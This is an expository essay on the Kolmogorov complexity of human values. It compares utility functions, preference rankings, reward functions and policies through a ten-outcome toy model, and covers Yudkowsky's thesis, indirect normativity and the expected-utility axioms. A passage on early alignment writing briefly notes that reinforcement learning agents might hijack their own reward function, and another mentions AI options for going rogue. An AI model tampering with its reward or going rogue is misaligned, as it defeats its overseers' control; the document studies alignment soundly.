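# Measuring the complexity of human values: utility function, preference ordering, reward function or policy

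## What it means to say that human values are complex

The complexity of value is the thesis that no short formula or computer program can exactly describe what people care about. It comes from AI alignment, the field that tries to get AI systems to pursue what people want. The standard statement of the thesis is in Arbital's *Complexity of value*, an encyclopedia article last revised in 2016 and written mainly by Eliezer Yudkowsky, who co-founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. He imagines programmers who must finish an AI and then leave it alone. The AI cannot question or study people afterwards, so it must start with everything it needs to act well. In that case, Yudkowsky claims, the AI's "preferences or utility function" would have to contain a large amount of data.

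His 2007 parable *The Hidden Complexity of Wishes* illustrates the worry. It describes the Outcome Pump, an imaginary machine that resets time until events satisfy a function its owner has set. As a safeguard, the function gives a huge negative value to any future in which the owner presses a regret button. A burning beam then crushes the owner before she can reach the button, and that future scores very well. The function left out something she cared about but had not thought to write down.

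Most of the evidence for the thesis is informal. Yudkowsky cites a list by the philosopher William Frankena of things that people in many cultures seem to value for their own sake, including health, knowledge, beauty, friendship, fairness, freedom, adventure and a good reputation. The items do not seem to reduce to one another, and Yudkowsky doubts that a page of Python code could encode them. His essay *Thou Art Godshatter* (2007) gives a reason to expect such a list. Natural selection favours only reproductive success, but early animal brains could not represent anything so abstract. Evolution instead produced rewards for things that tended to go with reproduction, such as sugar, sex, allies and discovery. Humans still pursue these things, whether or not they lead to children.

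This is a decent argument that human wants don't all come from a single principle, but it doesn't measure how complex they are. A thousand separate drives at a hundred bits each would total 100,000 bits, about 12 kilobytes, and the essay gives no reason to think that describing a drive takes a hundred bits rather than ten or a million.

The sources are also somewhat inconsistent about what exactly is long. Yudkowsky's opening sentence is about the preferences or utility function of an AI. A few lines later he writes of "the things we want AIs to want", which is wider and could include limits on how the AI may act. The LessWrong Wiki's separate article, also titled *Complexity of value*, applies the claim to people instead of machines, describing human values as complex and "our preferences" as resistant to compression. It then discusses how far the desire to survive can compress human choices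 and activities, which is a question about behaviour, and later calls terminal values (things wanted for their own sake) the human equivalents of a utility function.

A description of a person's behaviour is different from a description of her values. If she eats a biscuit that she meant to leave in the tin, that adds to the description of her behaviour, but perhaps not to the description of her values.

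### Kolmogorov complexity

Yudkowsky warns in *Complexity and Intelligence* that the word "complexity" can call to mind a huge machine full of gears and seem to explain things when it doesn't. The thesis that human values are complex requires the strict sense of the word, Kolmogorov complexity. The Kolmogorov complexity of an object x, written K(x), is the length in bits of the shortest program, in a fixed language, that outputs x. Ray Solomonoff, Andrey Kolmogorov and Gregory Chaitin developed the idea independently in the 1960s.

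Grünwald and Vitányi (2008), in *Algorithmic Information Theory*, use the example of a string of ten thousand 1s. Written out, the string takes 10,000 bits. A program that prints "1" ten thousand times in a loop is far shorter, because it needs only a fixed number of bits for the loop and about 14 bits for the number 10,000. The results of ten thousand fair coin tosses almost never have such a short program. Fewer than one such string in a thousand has a program more than ten bits shorter than the string itself.

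For a function, K is the length of the shortest program that computes it. A program for a utility function takes an outcome and returns a number. A program for a ranking can take two outcomes and return the better one, and a program for a policy takes a situation and returns an action. So all the candidates for "human values" have lengths in the same unit, though the lengths may be very different.

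The length depends on the programming language, but switching between two languages changes it by at most a fixed amount. The shortest Java program that prints a string becomes a Lisp description of that string if it is preceded by a Java-to-Lisp compiler written in Lisp. The shortest Lisp program can therefore be longer than the shortest Java program by at most the length of the compiler, whatever the string, and the same holds in the other direction. This result is called the invariance theorem. *Fundamental Limitation in Explaining AI* (2026) draws the usual conclusion that the value of K does not essentially depend on the choice of language.

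The choice of language matters less as strings get longer, because the compiler stays the same size. For a single object, which human values are on any reading, the choice can still matter. Grünwald and Vitányi point out that a bare statement of the form K(a) = b means little, since a change of language can shift b by a constant. One could even contrive a language with a one-letter command that outputs human values, and the theorem would still hold, with the missing bits now inside the constant. An estimate is therefore useful only for a named, ordinary language, and a gap between two estimates that is smaller than a compiler may not mean anything.

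K is also awkward because no program can compute it for every string. If a program could, a second program could use it to find and print the first string with a complexity of at least a million bits. The second program would consist of the first, which has a fixed size, plus a little search code and the number one million, which takes about 20 bits. If a million were replaced with a large enough number, the second program would be shorter than the complexity of the string it prints. This is a contradiction, because a string's complexity is the length of the shortest program that prints it.

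Upper bounds are much easier to find. Any program that prints x proves that K(x) is no greater than that program's length. A file compressor such as gzip therefore gives an upper bound, which is the length of the compressed file plus the fixed length of the decompressor. More searching can lower the bound, but nobody can tell in general when to stop, because a shorter program that is still running may yet print x. *Bridging Kolmogorov Complexity and Deep Learning* (2025) avoids this problem by using a resource-bounded version of K, which counts only programs that finish within fixed limits on steps and memory. This version is computable, and its value falls towards K as the limits rise.

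The complexity of value is hard to prove because it is a claim about a lower bound. A working ten-line specification of human values would refute it, but failed specifications do not prove it, however many there are, since each rules out only one short program. A formal proof is probably out of reach too, because Grünwald and Vitányi show that a sound formal system can certify only finitely many strings as incompressible. Yudkowsky accepts that there is no central demonstration that every simple proposal must fail, but argues that we should expect them to fail.

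The length also depends on what information the program is given. The conditional complexity K(x given y) is the length of the shortest program that outputs x when given y as input. Frankena's list, for example, is about 600 characters long, or some 5,000 bits. That is enough for a reader who already knows what friendship and fairness are, but a machine without those concepts would also need definitions of them, which would surely make up nearly all of the length. *Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity* (2026) applies the same idea to AI models. It measures a task's complexity by the length of the shortest program that performs the task to a given standard, and shows that access to a trained model can reduce that length but cannot increase it.

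### The objects, in a world of ten outcomes

The objects are easier to tell apart in a toy world with ten possible outcomes, A to J, exactly one of which will happen. We take the labels as given and don't count the bits needed to explain what A or J is. For real human values, that explanation may well take the most bits, but leaving it out makes the objects small enough to count.

A *utility function*, in the cardinal sense, assigns a number to each outcome and ranks gambles by the probability-weighted average of those numbers. Suppose that A gets 10, B gets 6 and C gets 0. A coin toss between A and C is worth 5, so B for certain is better. If B got 4 instead, the coin toss would be better. The scale has no natural zero or unit, so adding a constant to every number, or multiplying every number by the same positive constant, changes none of these comparisons. Functions that differ only in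 this way count as the same values and form an *equivalence class*.

A *preference ordering* ranks outcomes without assigning them numbers. The ordering "A, then B, then C" is the same whether B's utility is 6 or 4, so an ordering of outcomes is not enough to decide the coin-toss case. A *complete* ordering compares every pair of outcomes, while an *incomplete* one leaves some pairs uncompared. For example, a person might rank both C and D above E but have no view on how C compares with D, which is not the same as finding them equally good.

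A *reward function* is for agents that act over time. It assigns a number to each state and action, and the agent adds up the numbers as it goes. We can fit one into the toy world by treating the ten outcomes as ten states that an agent can move between. The agent's total then depends on its route as well as on where it ends up.

A *policy* is a rule that gives the action an agent takes in each situation, including its mistakes. The simplest kind is a *choice function*, which gives the option the agent takes from each menu of outcomes. Someone may think A is better than B and still take B whenever the menu lists B first. That habit is part of her policy, but whether it is also part of her values is a matter of interpretation. People who want to separate the two use a *planner*, a rule that turns a reward function into a policy and so represents the agent's skill and biases.

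Some researchers already measure the complexity of a utility function separately from that of a policy. *Towards Measuring Goal-Directedness in AI Systems* (2024) defines a utility function's complexity as the number of bits that specify it on a given machine. It also describes a proposal by the alignment researcher Vanessa Kosoy that takes the difference between the complexity of a policy and that of a utility function the policy serves well.

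### The counting bound

If there are finitely many objects of some kind, say N, you can describe any one of them by putting them all in a fixed order and giving its position. This takes log2 N bits, rounded up to a whole number, so no object needs a longer description than that. Grünwald and Vitányi give the example of the teletype, which has 32 characters and so needs 5 bits for each. The quantity log2 N is the *counting bound*.

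In the ten-outcome world, naming the best outcome takes log2 10, or about 3.3 bits, which rounds up to 4. Sorting the outcomes into acceptable and unacceptable takes 10 bits, one for each outcome. A complete ranking without ties is one of 10 × 9 × … × 1 = 3,628,800 possibilities, so it takes log2 3,628,800, or about 21.8 bits, which rounds up to 22. One person's values in this world therefore take up to 4, 10 or 22 bits to describe, depending on how much detail the description must include.

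These figures are counts, not values of K. The word "print" alone takes 40 bits in the usual 8-bit code, so at this scale K would depend mostly on the choice of programming language. The counts don't depend on that choice because they take the ordered list of possibilities as given.

The counting bound covers the worst case, but it is also close to the typical case for a ranking picked at random. No code can give more than about one ranking in 890 a description shorter than 12 bits, because there are only 4,095 binary strings that short. But real rankings are not picked at random. Suppose that A to J differ only in how many people go hungry, from none in A to nine in J. The rule "fewer is better" then orders all ten. With a million outcomes of this kind, the counting bound rises to about 18.5 million bits, but the same three-word rule still orders them all. A large number of possible values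 is therefore not evidence that actual values are complex.

Yudkowsky's argument comes close to this mistake. He notes that most 1,000-byte strings do not compress, and that fewer than one in 1,024 would shrink to 990 bytes. This understates his case, since ten bytes are 80 bits and the true fraction is below one in 2^80. But both figures apply to strings picked at random, and the dispute is over whether human values resemble such a string. The argument that they do has to rest on the story about evolution, which explains why wants are many and unrelated but does not measure their complexity in bits.

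Proponents care about the number of bits because it implies how unlikely it is to arrive at human values by chance. In the ten-outcome world, a ranking picked at random has a one in 3,628,800 chance of being right, and every further bit halves that chance. The LessWrong Wiki similarly argues that, since human values have high Kolmogorov complexity, a random artificial general intelligence is very unlikely to maximise them. But AI systems may not get their goals by anything like a random draw. Even if they did, the odds would depend on whether the AI had to match a best outcome, a ranking or a full utility function.

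## Choosing the object that the question calls for

Anyone who estimates the complexity of values has to start from a task, because the task determines what they would need to write down. Researchers often skip this step. *Toward a Theory of Value in AI Alignment* (Smart, Ahmed and colleagues, 2026) reviews 94 papers that treat values as a central subject, selected from 576 that cite four influential works on alignment. Most of the 94 do not define values, and they rely heavily on preferences as a stand-in. An estimate of "the complexity of values" based on such work could refer to a ranking, a reward function or plain behaviour.

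The table matches four common tasks to objects. Its last column lists what the person doing the task usually already has, which doesn't count towards the length.

| Task | Object to measure | Reason | Already available |
|---|---|---|---|
| Writing an AI's goal by hand | Utility function | The AI has to choose between gambles, and a ranking of outcomes doesn't settle those choices | Nothing about people except what the programmers write |
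| Respecting what people prefer | Preference ordering, perhaps with gaps | For certain outcomes, it is enough to know which one a person prefers | The options, in terms the person understands |
| Training an agent in a known environment | Reward function | The training method adds up numbers for states and actions | The environment and its rules |
| Predicting or imitating people | Policy | A forecast has to include habits and mistakes | The situation, and often records of past behaviour |

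The first row describes the AI that early writers on alignment worried about. *Intelligence Explosion and Machine Ethics*, a paper on the goals of self-improving AI, considers a future system whose utility function "encodes value for states of affairs". It sets aside reinforcement learning agents, which only maximise expected reward and might hijack their own reward function.

Not every AI needs a goal of this kind. *How human-like do safe AI motivations need to be* argues for building systems that follow instructions safely. In such systems, the most important motivation is to reject options for going rogue, and it applies to actions rather than long-term outcomes. A programmer building one needs a rule that sorts actions into acceptable and unacceptable. With ten possible actions, the rule would take at most 10 bits, and the length of a full utility function would be a poor guide to the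 rule's length.

The preference ordering in the second row covers only outcomes that are certain, so helping a patient choose between treatments with different risks calls for a utility function. The reward function in the third row can be short because much of the information is already in the environment. For example, the reward for a chess program can be as short as "one point for a win", because the environment includes the rules of chess.

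The last row is the easiest to confuse with the others. A reader commenting on Kaj Sotala's 2010 LessWrong post *Applying utility functions to humans considered harmful* asked whether Sotala doubted that utility functions could model human behaviour or that they could model human values. The reader pointed out that modelling behaviour matters for predicting what people will do, and modelling values matters for working out what they should do or what we want an AI to do. One example is the person who prefers A to B but picks B whenever the menu lists it first. A program that imitates her has to copy the habit, while an assistant that chooses for her should give her A.

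### What the description can take for granted

The chess reward is short only because the rules come free. So the second choice behind any estimate is what information to supply. Write V for a person's values, in whatever form the task calls for, and y for the information supplied. Two inequalities limit how much difference y can make:

K(V given y) ≤ K(V) + c

K(V) ≤ K(y) + K(V given y) + d

Here c is a small constant, and d grows at most with the logarithm of the lengths. The first inequality holds because a program can ignore y. The second holds because a program can first generate y and then use it. Supplying y can therefore save at most roughly K(y) bits, so a short y cannot replace a long description.

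In the ten-outcome world, a ranking takes up to 22 bits when A to J are bare labels. Suppose y is a model of the world that gives the number of hungry people in each outcome, and we know that the ranking depends only on hunger. One bit is then enough to specify the ranking, because we only have to choose between "fewer is better" and "more is better".

Now suppose y is a record of the person's choices from all 45 pairs of outcomes. If she makes no mistakes, a short sorting program recovers the whole ranking. But if A and B are her top two and she chooses between them by taking whichever comes first on the menu, the record doesn't show which she prefers, and the program needs one more bit to specify their order.

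The differences could be very large for real human values, because definitions of concepts such as friendship probably take up most of the program's length. A model of physics alone would shorten the program only a little, since the program would still have to specify which arrangements of matter are friendships.

*Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) suggests that large language models learn the roles that words play in human thought and may approximate the meaning of many evaluative concepts. A program with access to such a model could refer to the concept of fairness using about as many bits as it takes to encode the word. It would still need more bits to specify how fairness weighs against everything else.

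Records of behaviour add a different kind of complexity, because they require instructions for inferring values from them. The same behaviour can fit several combinations of preference and mistake. *Toy model of preference, bias, and extra information* (Armstrong, 2021) illustrates the argument that a person's preferences and biases contain more information than her behaviour does.

An engineer who points out that a chatbot already understands "be kind" is talking about K(V given the chatbot), which doesn't contradict a theorist who thinks K(V) is huge.

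### The conditions in Yudkowsky's thesis

Yudkowsky's version of the thesis settles some of these choices. His AI cannot observe humans any further, so any model of humans that the programmers build in counts towards the length.

Yudkowsky also excludes "meta" solutions. When a reader asked what this meant, his examples included an AI that learns values from labelled examples and asks about ambiguous cases, and an AI that models human minds and does what they mean. He also listed coherent extrapolated volition, his own proposal that an AI should do what people would want if they knew more and had thought for longer. All of these specify goals indirectly, whereas the thesis is about goals that programmers write down directly. Yudkowsky thinks complex values make indirect methods necessary, so a short indirect method would not refute him.

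The thesis also differs slightly from a claim about K(V), because Yudkowsky asks only for a goal that achieves enough of the possible value, perhaps 90% or even 20%. A rough goal could in principle be much shorter than an exact one, so a large K(V) does not establish the thesis by itself. He fills this gap by claiming separately that value is fragile, so that an AI with 950 bytes of a 1,000-byte definition might achieve none of the value rather than 95% of it. That claim needs its own evidence. He also requires that people could reliably know the specification to be right, so a short program that works by luck would not count against the thesis.

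The remaining condition is that the computation must be feasible and morally acceptable. Without this condition, the thesis could fail on a technicality. Yudkowsky imagines a simple Turing machine with about 100 internal states. The machine, an idealised computer that follows a fixed table of rules, re-runs entire evolutionary histories, goes through a hundred billion intelligent species and picks out one that resembles humanity.

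With two symbols on its tape, such a machine has a table of 200 entries at just under 9 bits each, or about 1,700 bits. This is about a third the length of Frankena's list in plain English. Specifying one species out of a hundred billion takes 37 more bits. Nobody has written this machine, and a real one would also need instructions for extracting the species' values once it found the species, but the definition of K does not rule it out.

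Simulating evolutionary histories would take too long. Life on Earth took roughly four billion years to produce humans. A computer that simulated the planet a million times faster would need 4,000 years for one such history, and 400 trillion years for a hundred billion of them in sequence. The simulations would also create and discard vast numbers of thinking beings, which Yudkowsky considers unacceptable in itself.

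Szabo (1994), in *Measuring Complexity*, describes logical depth, the amount of computation needed to produce a pattern, which is distinct from the number of bits needed to describe it. A hot gas takes many bits to describe but is logically shallow, because the process that creates it does not favor any arrangement over another. Human values could be the opposite, with a short description that takes a very large amount of computation to unfold.

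The alignment researcher Paul Christiano (2011), in *Hazards for formal specifications*, raises a related problem for human behaviour. If the universe is deterministic and has a short description, then the best specification of a person's behaviour is essentially that description, from which we learn nothing about the person in particular. A beetle's behaviour would have the same specification, except for a different pointer to where the beetle lives. An estimate meant to describe people therefore needs to use the resource-bounded version of K and state the limit on computation.

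### Short pointers to long values

The indirect methods that Yudkowsky sets aside are often called indirect normativity. The Effective Altruism Forum wiki's entry on the term defines it as specifying an AI's values by reference to something else, such as what a rational agent would value under idealised conditions.

Christiano writes in *Indirect decision theory* that a utility function U over possible worlds can probably describe his preferences, but he doubts that U has a simple specification and is sure that he doesn't know it. So he defines the utility of a world as how good he would judge it to be "after an idealized process of reflection".

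That definition fits on one line, however long U is. Similarly, a ten-character library shelf mark can pick out a novel of a million characters, but only in a library that holds the novel. Christiano's definition likewise needs Christiano, or a very detailed model of him. Given such a model, describing U takes only the bits that define the reflection. Without one, the description has to include the model too, and its total length is an upper bound on K(U).

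If we define values by pointing to a person's judgment, we still have to choose what that person judges. Christiano offers one function that scores possible worlds by how good he would judge them on reflection, and a second that scores actions in the same way. He thinks the second may be easier to define, because possible worlds are vast and we might have to think for a long time and become very different people to judge them, whereas actions are "close to home".

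"On reflection" also needs a precise definition. *On the limits of idealized values* lists several candidates, including full access to the relevant information, vivid acquaintance with the facts, the removal of biases, and the end point of argument or voting between different perspectives. Choosing one of these four from a list takes only two bits, but defining "bias" or "relevant information" so that a machine could apply the definition might take far more.

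*A formalization of indirect normativity* (Christiano, 2012) tried to specify a pointer precisely. The basic idea is to emulate a human, place the emulation in a hypothetical environment with powerful resources, and adopt whatever values it eventually settles on. Christiano said this was, to his knowledge, the first precise specification of a goal that was "not terrible", though he did not consider it an adequate solution. He later said he had been aiming for code that would output the utility if it ran for a very long time. An AI would have to reason about the output without running the code, and he accepted that it might not be able to.

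*Extrapolating values without outsourcing* objects that the proposal only formalises handing the problem to simulated people. Its alternative is to work out the human decision procedure from neuroscience, idealise it by its own standards and give the result to the AI. The objection is fair if the aim is to learn what human values are, because we would learn very little about them from a short pointer. An AI might still be able to use one.

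### Complex values and complex outcomes

People sometimes confuse the complexity of values with the complexity of the world those values would produce. A 2010 LessWrong discussion covers mistakes in both directions.

The opening post describes an alien who has all the values of a typical human, plus a desire to fill the universe with "orgasmium" that far outweighs the rest. While he lacks the power to do this, he is hard to tell apart from an ordinary person. If he passes his values on to a superintelligent AI, the universe becomes rather simple, although his values are as complex as anyone's. The post suggests that humans may be a little like this. Most of our wants may be easy to satisfy with the resources of a galaxy, in which case the few that keep growing would largely shape the future. This assumes that the values are added together. If one value multiplies another, the easily satisfied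 ones would still matter.

One commenter thought the real problem was the opposite mistake, inferring complicated values from a complicated outcome. "Have as many offspring as possible" and "win at Go" are both short goals, yet pursuing either can lead to very elaborate outcomes.

But looking elaborate is different from having high Kolmogorov complexity. The Mandelbrot set, a famous fractal, has endless detail, and a few lines of code can draw it. Another participant gave a general argument. If the set of possible outcomes is finite, a program can go through them all, score each one with the utility function and print the best. So, for some constant c:

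K(best outcome) ≤ K(set of outcomes) + K(utility function) + c

If the goal and the set of outcomes are both simple, then so is the outcome that this program prints, however intricate it looks.

Later comments added two qualifications. A real galaxy itself contains a lot of information, so the set of outcomes may not be simple. A simple goal can also have many equally good solutions, most of them complex. For example, the equation sin x = 0 has infinitely many roots, and almost all of them take many bits to specify.

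In the ten-outcome world, naming the best outcome never takes more than 4 bits, even when the full ranking takes 22, so we can't infer the complexity of a ranking from its top item. We can infer complex values from an outcome only if it is the best one and is still incompressible after we supply the set of options. The utility function would then have to contain the missing bits. The richness of human cities and literature doesn't meet this standard, because much of the detail may come from history and chance.

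### Objections to preference as a model of values

So far we have assumed that a ranking or a utility function can represent what someone values. Sotala disputes this for humans in *Applying utility functions to humans considered harmful*. He grants that an "insanely complex" utility function could model a person in principle, but thinks other models are more useful. He does think utility functions suit AI design, because we want an AI to be predictable and have stable preferences.

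His example is decision field theory, which starts from ordinary expected utility and adds features in stages, including wandering attention, a threshold for ending deliberation and the influence of earlier experience. If this theory is roughly right, many of the bits in the insanely complex function would describe how a person decides rather than what she values.

In *Defining Human Values for Value Learners*, Sotala (2016) argues that the concept of preference is inadequate for defining values, because it treats a person as a black box that outputs choices. One of his examples is a test in which a child points at one of two trays of treats and receives the other. Three-year-olds often point at the tray with five treats and get the tray with two, even though they understand the rule. If we inferred preferences from choices alone, we would have to conclude that these children want fewer treats.

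Another example concerns new situations. American law once gave landowners the space above their land, to an indefinite height. After the aeroplane was invented, Congress made the airways public, and the Supreme Court upheld this in 1946. A bare preference for unlimited ownership doesn't include the reasons for it, so it doesn't help in deciding whether to make an exception for aircraft.

Sotala proposes that values are concepts that a person has come to associate with reward and that now carry a positive or negative feeling. An AI would map these concepts and feelings, then use the map to generate rankings. On this view, the map is the object to measure, though nobody could count its bits yet. Sotala admits that the framework is not yet specific enough to make new predictions, does not fully explain why people act against their own higher-order desires, and does not guarantee consistent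 rankings.

There are some good arguments for the simpler models. A commenter on Sotala's post argued that microeconomics predicts a good deal from a very simple model of rational choice, and doubted that decision field theory predicts enough to justify its extra complexity. Sotala agreed that utility functions can be useful simplifications. Yudkowsky's *Fake Utility Functions* adds that a utility function can have any number of terms, so the variety of human values is not an argument against using one.

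Another commenter denied that the function had to be insanely complex. We can take any model of a person's behaviour and assign utility 1 to the action it outputs and 0 to every other action. This utility function takes barely more bits to specify than the model. The point is correct but not very helpful, since the function only repeats what the person does. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues call a similar function, which assigns utility 1 only to the observed sequence of actions, degenerate.

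Zhi-Xuan and colleagues criticize the preference model, but they also give what may be the best argument for it. One could avoid utility functions by listing comparisons between whole histories of the universe, but the list would be extremely long and would offer little guidance in new situations. Utility and reward functions are useful partly because they are compact, and Zhi-Xuan and colleagues want any replacement to be compact too.

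Peter Eckersley, in *Impossibility and Uncertainty Theorems in AI Value Alignment*, raises a harder problem, which is that the right utility function may not exist. He draws on theorems about ranking populations by the philosopher Gustaf Arrhenius. We can illustrate one of them with made-up welfare levels:

1. Some population in which everyone has welfare 100 is at least as good as any population, however large, in which everyone has welfare 3.
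2. Raising everyone in the first population to 101 and adding a crowd of people at welfare 1, whose lives are still worth living, does not make things worse.
3. For a crowd of the right size, a population of the same total size with everyone at welfare 2 is at least as good as the unequal mixture.
4. Raising everyone from 2 to 3 makes things better.

Steps 2 to 4 together imply that the final population, with everyone at welfare 3, is better than the original one, but step 1 implies that it isn't. No complete ranking can therefore satisfy all four conditions, and neither can a utility function, since it would produce such a ranking. If human values include all four conditions, no utility function captures those values, so there is none whose length could be measured.

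Learning from human feedback doesn't avoid the problem if the result is still a complete ranking. Eckersley recommends either probabilities over several rankings or a ranking with gaps. The gaps have to cover at least two of the four steps, because any three steps determine the fourth.

A defender can reply that the theorem is about comparing populations, and that one person's ranking of her own options may still be consistent. But for an AI with power over who will exist, the defender would have to give up one of the conditions. Some philosophers do this by accepting that a vast population with lives barely worth living can be better than a smaller, very happy one. Eckersley thinks it would be irresponsible to build such a choice into an AI while people disagree so much. Recording which of the four conditions to drop would take two bits, but philosophers have been arguing about such paradoxes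 since Derek Parfit published the first one in 1984.

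## Measuring a utility function and the ranking it contains

Eckersley's worry was that no utility function may fit what people believe about populations. For one person choosing between gambles, John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern worked out in 1944 exactly when a utility function exists. A gamble, in their sense, is a set of outcomes with known probabilities. Their theorem has four axioms, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory* (2015) sets out roughly as follows:

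1. *Completeness.* Given any two gambles, the person prefers one of them or finds them equally good.
2. *Transitivity.* If she finds P at least as good as Q, and Q at least as good as R, then she finds P at least as good as R.
3. *Continuity.* If Q lies between P and R in her ranking, some mixture of P and R is exactly as good as Q.
4. *Independence.* If P is at least as good as Q, then a chance of P, with R otherwise, is at least as good as the same chance of Q, with R otherwise.

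Suppose there are finitely many outcomes. The person's preferences satisfy all four axioms if and only if there is a function u on outcomes whose expected value ranks gambles exactly as she does. If u and v are two such functions, then v = au + b for some constants a and b, with a positive.

Li (2025), in *From Axioms to Algorithms*, checked the theorem in Lean 4, a language for proofs that a computer can verify. The proof builds the utility function directly, assigning 1 to the best outcome and 0 to the worst. For any other outcome x, continuity guarantees that there is a probability u(x) at which the person is indifferent between getting x for certain and a gamble that gives the best outcome with probability u(x) and the worst otherwise. Independence implies that she is also indifferent to replacing every prize in a gamble with its matching best-or-worst gamble. Each gamble then reduces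 to a single chance of the best outcome, which equals the gamble's expected utility, and she prefers whichever gamble has the larger chance.

### Removing the arbitrary scale

The constants a and b make K(u) hard to measure. The Stanford Encyclopedia gives the example of a traveller who ranks Cardiff above Bangkok above Amsterdam, and is indifferent between Bangkok and a gamble with a 3/4 chance of Cardiff and a 1/4 chance of Amsterdam. We can write her utilities as 1, 3/4 and 0, or as 5, 4 and 1, because the second function is four times the first, plus one.

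We could also multiply the first function by a random thousand-digit whole number. A program for the result has to contain those digits, which adds about 3,300 bits, and the traveller still makes the same choices. So we can make the utility function we write down as complex as we like, whatever the person values.

One remedy is to take the shortest program for any function in the equivalence class. Write K\*(u) for the smallest value of K(au + b), over all b and all positive a. Another remedy is to agree on a normal form N(u), such as the one from the proof, with the worst outcome at 0 and the best at 1:

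N(u) = (u − lowest value) / (highest value − lowest value)

It hardly matters which remedy we choose, because for some constant c:

K\*(u) ≤ K(N(u)) ≤ K\*(u) + c

The first inequality holds because N(u) is a member of the class. The second holds because a program can take the member with the shortest description, find its highest and lowest values and rescale it. The constant c covers the rescaling code, plus one bit to flag the case where the person is indifferent between all outcomes and there is nothing to rescale.

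Finding the highest and lowest values requires checking every outcome, which is easy for ten outcomes but infeasible for all possible futures of the world. In that case, any two outcomes that the person ranks differently can serve as the 0 and the 1.

We can also normalise two functions to check quickly whether they express the same values. Li gives a holidaymaker utilities of 1 for Paris, 0.7 for Rome and 0 for a remote village, and lists 5, 3.5 and 1 as an equivalent set. If we subtract 1 from each number in the second set and divide by 4, Rome comes out at 0.625 instead of 0.7, so the two sets express slightly different values. Rome's utility in the second set should have been 3.8.

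The normal form discards information that matters if "human values" means the values of many people. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out that two people can have identical utility functions in this sense while one finds Cardiff a dream come true and the other finds it the best of a bad lot. The theorem provides no way to compare their utilities. To add up the utilities of ten people, we would need nine more numbers to relate their scales, and these would have to come from an ethical view about how to weigh people.

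### Counting bits for ten outcomes

The strict ranking of the ten outcomes took about 21.8 bits. If ties are allowed, there are 102,247,563 possible rankings, according to the entry *Fubini numbers* in OEIS, an online catalogue of integer sequences. Specifying one of them takes about 26.6 bits.

We also have to choose a precision for a utility function, since an arbitrary number between 0 and 1 has infinitely many digits. Eight bits allow 256 evenly spaced levels. Picking the best and worst outcomes takes about 6.5 bits, since there are 90 ways to do it, and the other eight outcomes take 8 bits each. The total is 70.5 bits. Ten unnormalised numbers would have taken 80 bits, so the arbitrary scale accounted for 9.5 of them.

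| Description | Possibilities | Bits |
|---|---|---|
| Strict ranking | 3,628,800 | 21.8 |
| Ranking with ties | 102,247,563 | 26.6 |
| Normalised utility, 4-bit precision | 90 × 16^8 | 38.5 |
| Normalised utility, 8-bit precision | 90 × 256^8 | 70.5 |
| Normalised utility, 16-bit precision | 90 × 65,536^8 | 134.5 |

The utility figures are slightly too high because the count includes a function more than once if several of its outcomes tie for best or worst. At 8 bits, the excess is less than 0.05 bits.

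We can split the 70.5 bits into a ranking and a spacing. If no outcomes tie, the ranking takes 21.8 bits. The spacing is a choice of 8 of the 254 levels strictly between 0 and 1, which takes about 48.5 bits. The sum is a little under 70.5 because it leaves out ties. Each extra bit of precision adds 8 bits to the total, essentially all of them to the spacing, while the ranking stays at 21.8. So whether a utility function comes out three times or six times as complex as a ranking depends mostly on the precision chosen.

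Rounding utilities to 256 evenly spaced levels from 0 to 1 changes each utility, and so the expected utility of any gamble, by at most 1/510. The rounded function therefore still ranks two gambles correctly if their original expected utilities differed by more than 1/255.

### What the spacing records

Two people can both rank outcome A above B and B above C but assign B different utilities. On a scale where A is 1 and C is 0, one person puts B at 0.5 and the other puts it at 0.9. They make the same choice whenever the options are certain. But if they can have either B for certain or a gamble with a 70% chance of A and a 30% chance of C, the first person takes the gamble and the second keeps B, because she would need a chance of A above 90%. The spacing between the utilities reflects how much risk a person would accept to get something better.

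The ranking in this example covers only sure outcomes. Suppose the two people also rank a ladder of 257 gambles between A and C, in which the chance of A rises from 0 to 1 in steps of 1/256. The first person places B halfway up the ladder and the second places it nine-tenths of the way up. Specifying which of the 256 gaps B falls into takes 8 bits, the same as writing its utility to 8-bit precision.

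Much of the contrast between utility functions and preference orderings disappears once the ordering covers gambles. By the theorem, a complete ordering of all gambles that satisfies the axioms contains the same information as the utility function, apart from the arbitrary scale. Whether preferences are simpler than utilities can therefore depend on which options the preferences cover.

A ranking of gambles takes far less information to describe if it satisfies the axioms. Ten outcomes with probabilities in whole percentages give about 4.3 trillion different gambles, and an arbitrary ranking of them would take around 170 trillion bits to describe. If the ranking satisfies the axioms, we need only the names of the best and worst outcomes and eight numbers for the others.

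Real people don't always satisfy them, though. The best-known counterexample comes from the economist Maurice Allais, and the Stanford Encyclopedia presents a version with 100 numbered tickets, one of which wins:

- In the first choice, one option pays $2,400 whatever happens. The other pays nothing on ticket 1, $2,500 on tickets 2 to 34 and $2,400 on the rest.
- In the second choice, one option pays $2,400 on tickets 1 to 34. The other pays $2,500 on tickets 2 to 34. Neither pays anything on the remaining tickets.

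Many people take the sure $2,400 in the first choice and the chance of $2,500 in the second. Within each choice, tickets 35 to 100 pay the same under both options, so they cancel out. The first preference then requires 34 × u($2,400) to be greater than u($0) + 33 × u($2,500), and the second requires it to be smaller, so no utility function on amounts of money can fit both preferences.

We could make the utility function fit her choices by treating "nothing, after turning down a sure $2,400" as a separate outcome that is worse than plain nothing. In the ten-outcome world, each extra outcome would add another 8 bits. Adding this one seems reasonable if she really would feel worse. But if we add an outcome whenever a choice fails to fit, the function will just list her choices, like the degenerate functions that Zhi-Xuan and colleagues criticise.

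### Converting between the two

A short program can turn a utility function u into a ranking of sure outcomes by comparing the numbers u assigns to them. Therefore K(ranking) ≤ K(u) + c, provided that the program can determine when two numbers are equal.

Turning a ranking of sure outcomes into *some* utility function takes just as little information, because we can space the outcomes evenly. Ten outcomes would get the values 1, 8/9, 7/9 and so on down to 0. This function has the right order, but we made up the attitude to risk it implies. To get the person's own function, we have to add their actual spacing, which takes up to about 48.5 bits at 8-bit precision.

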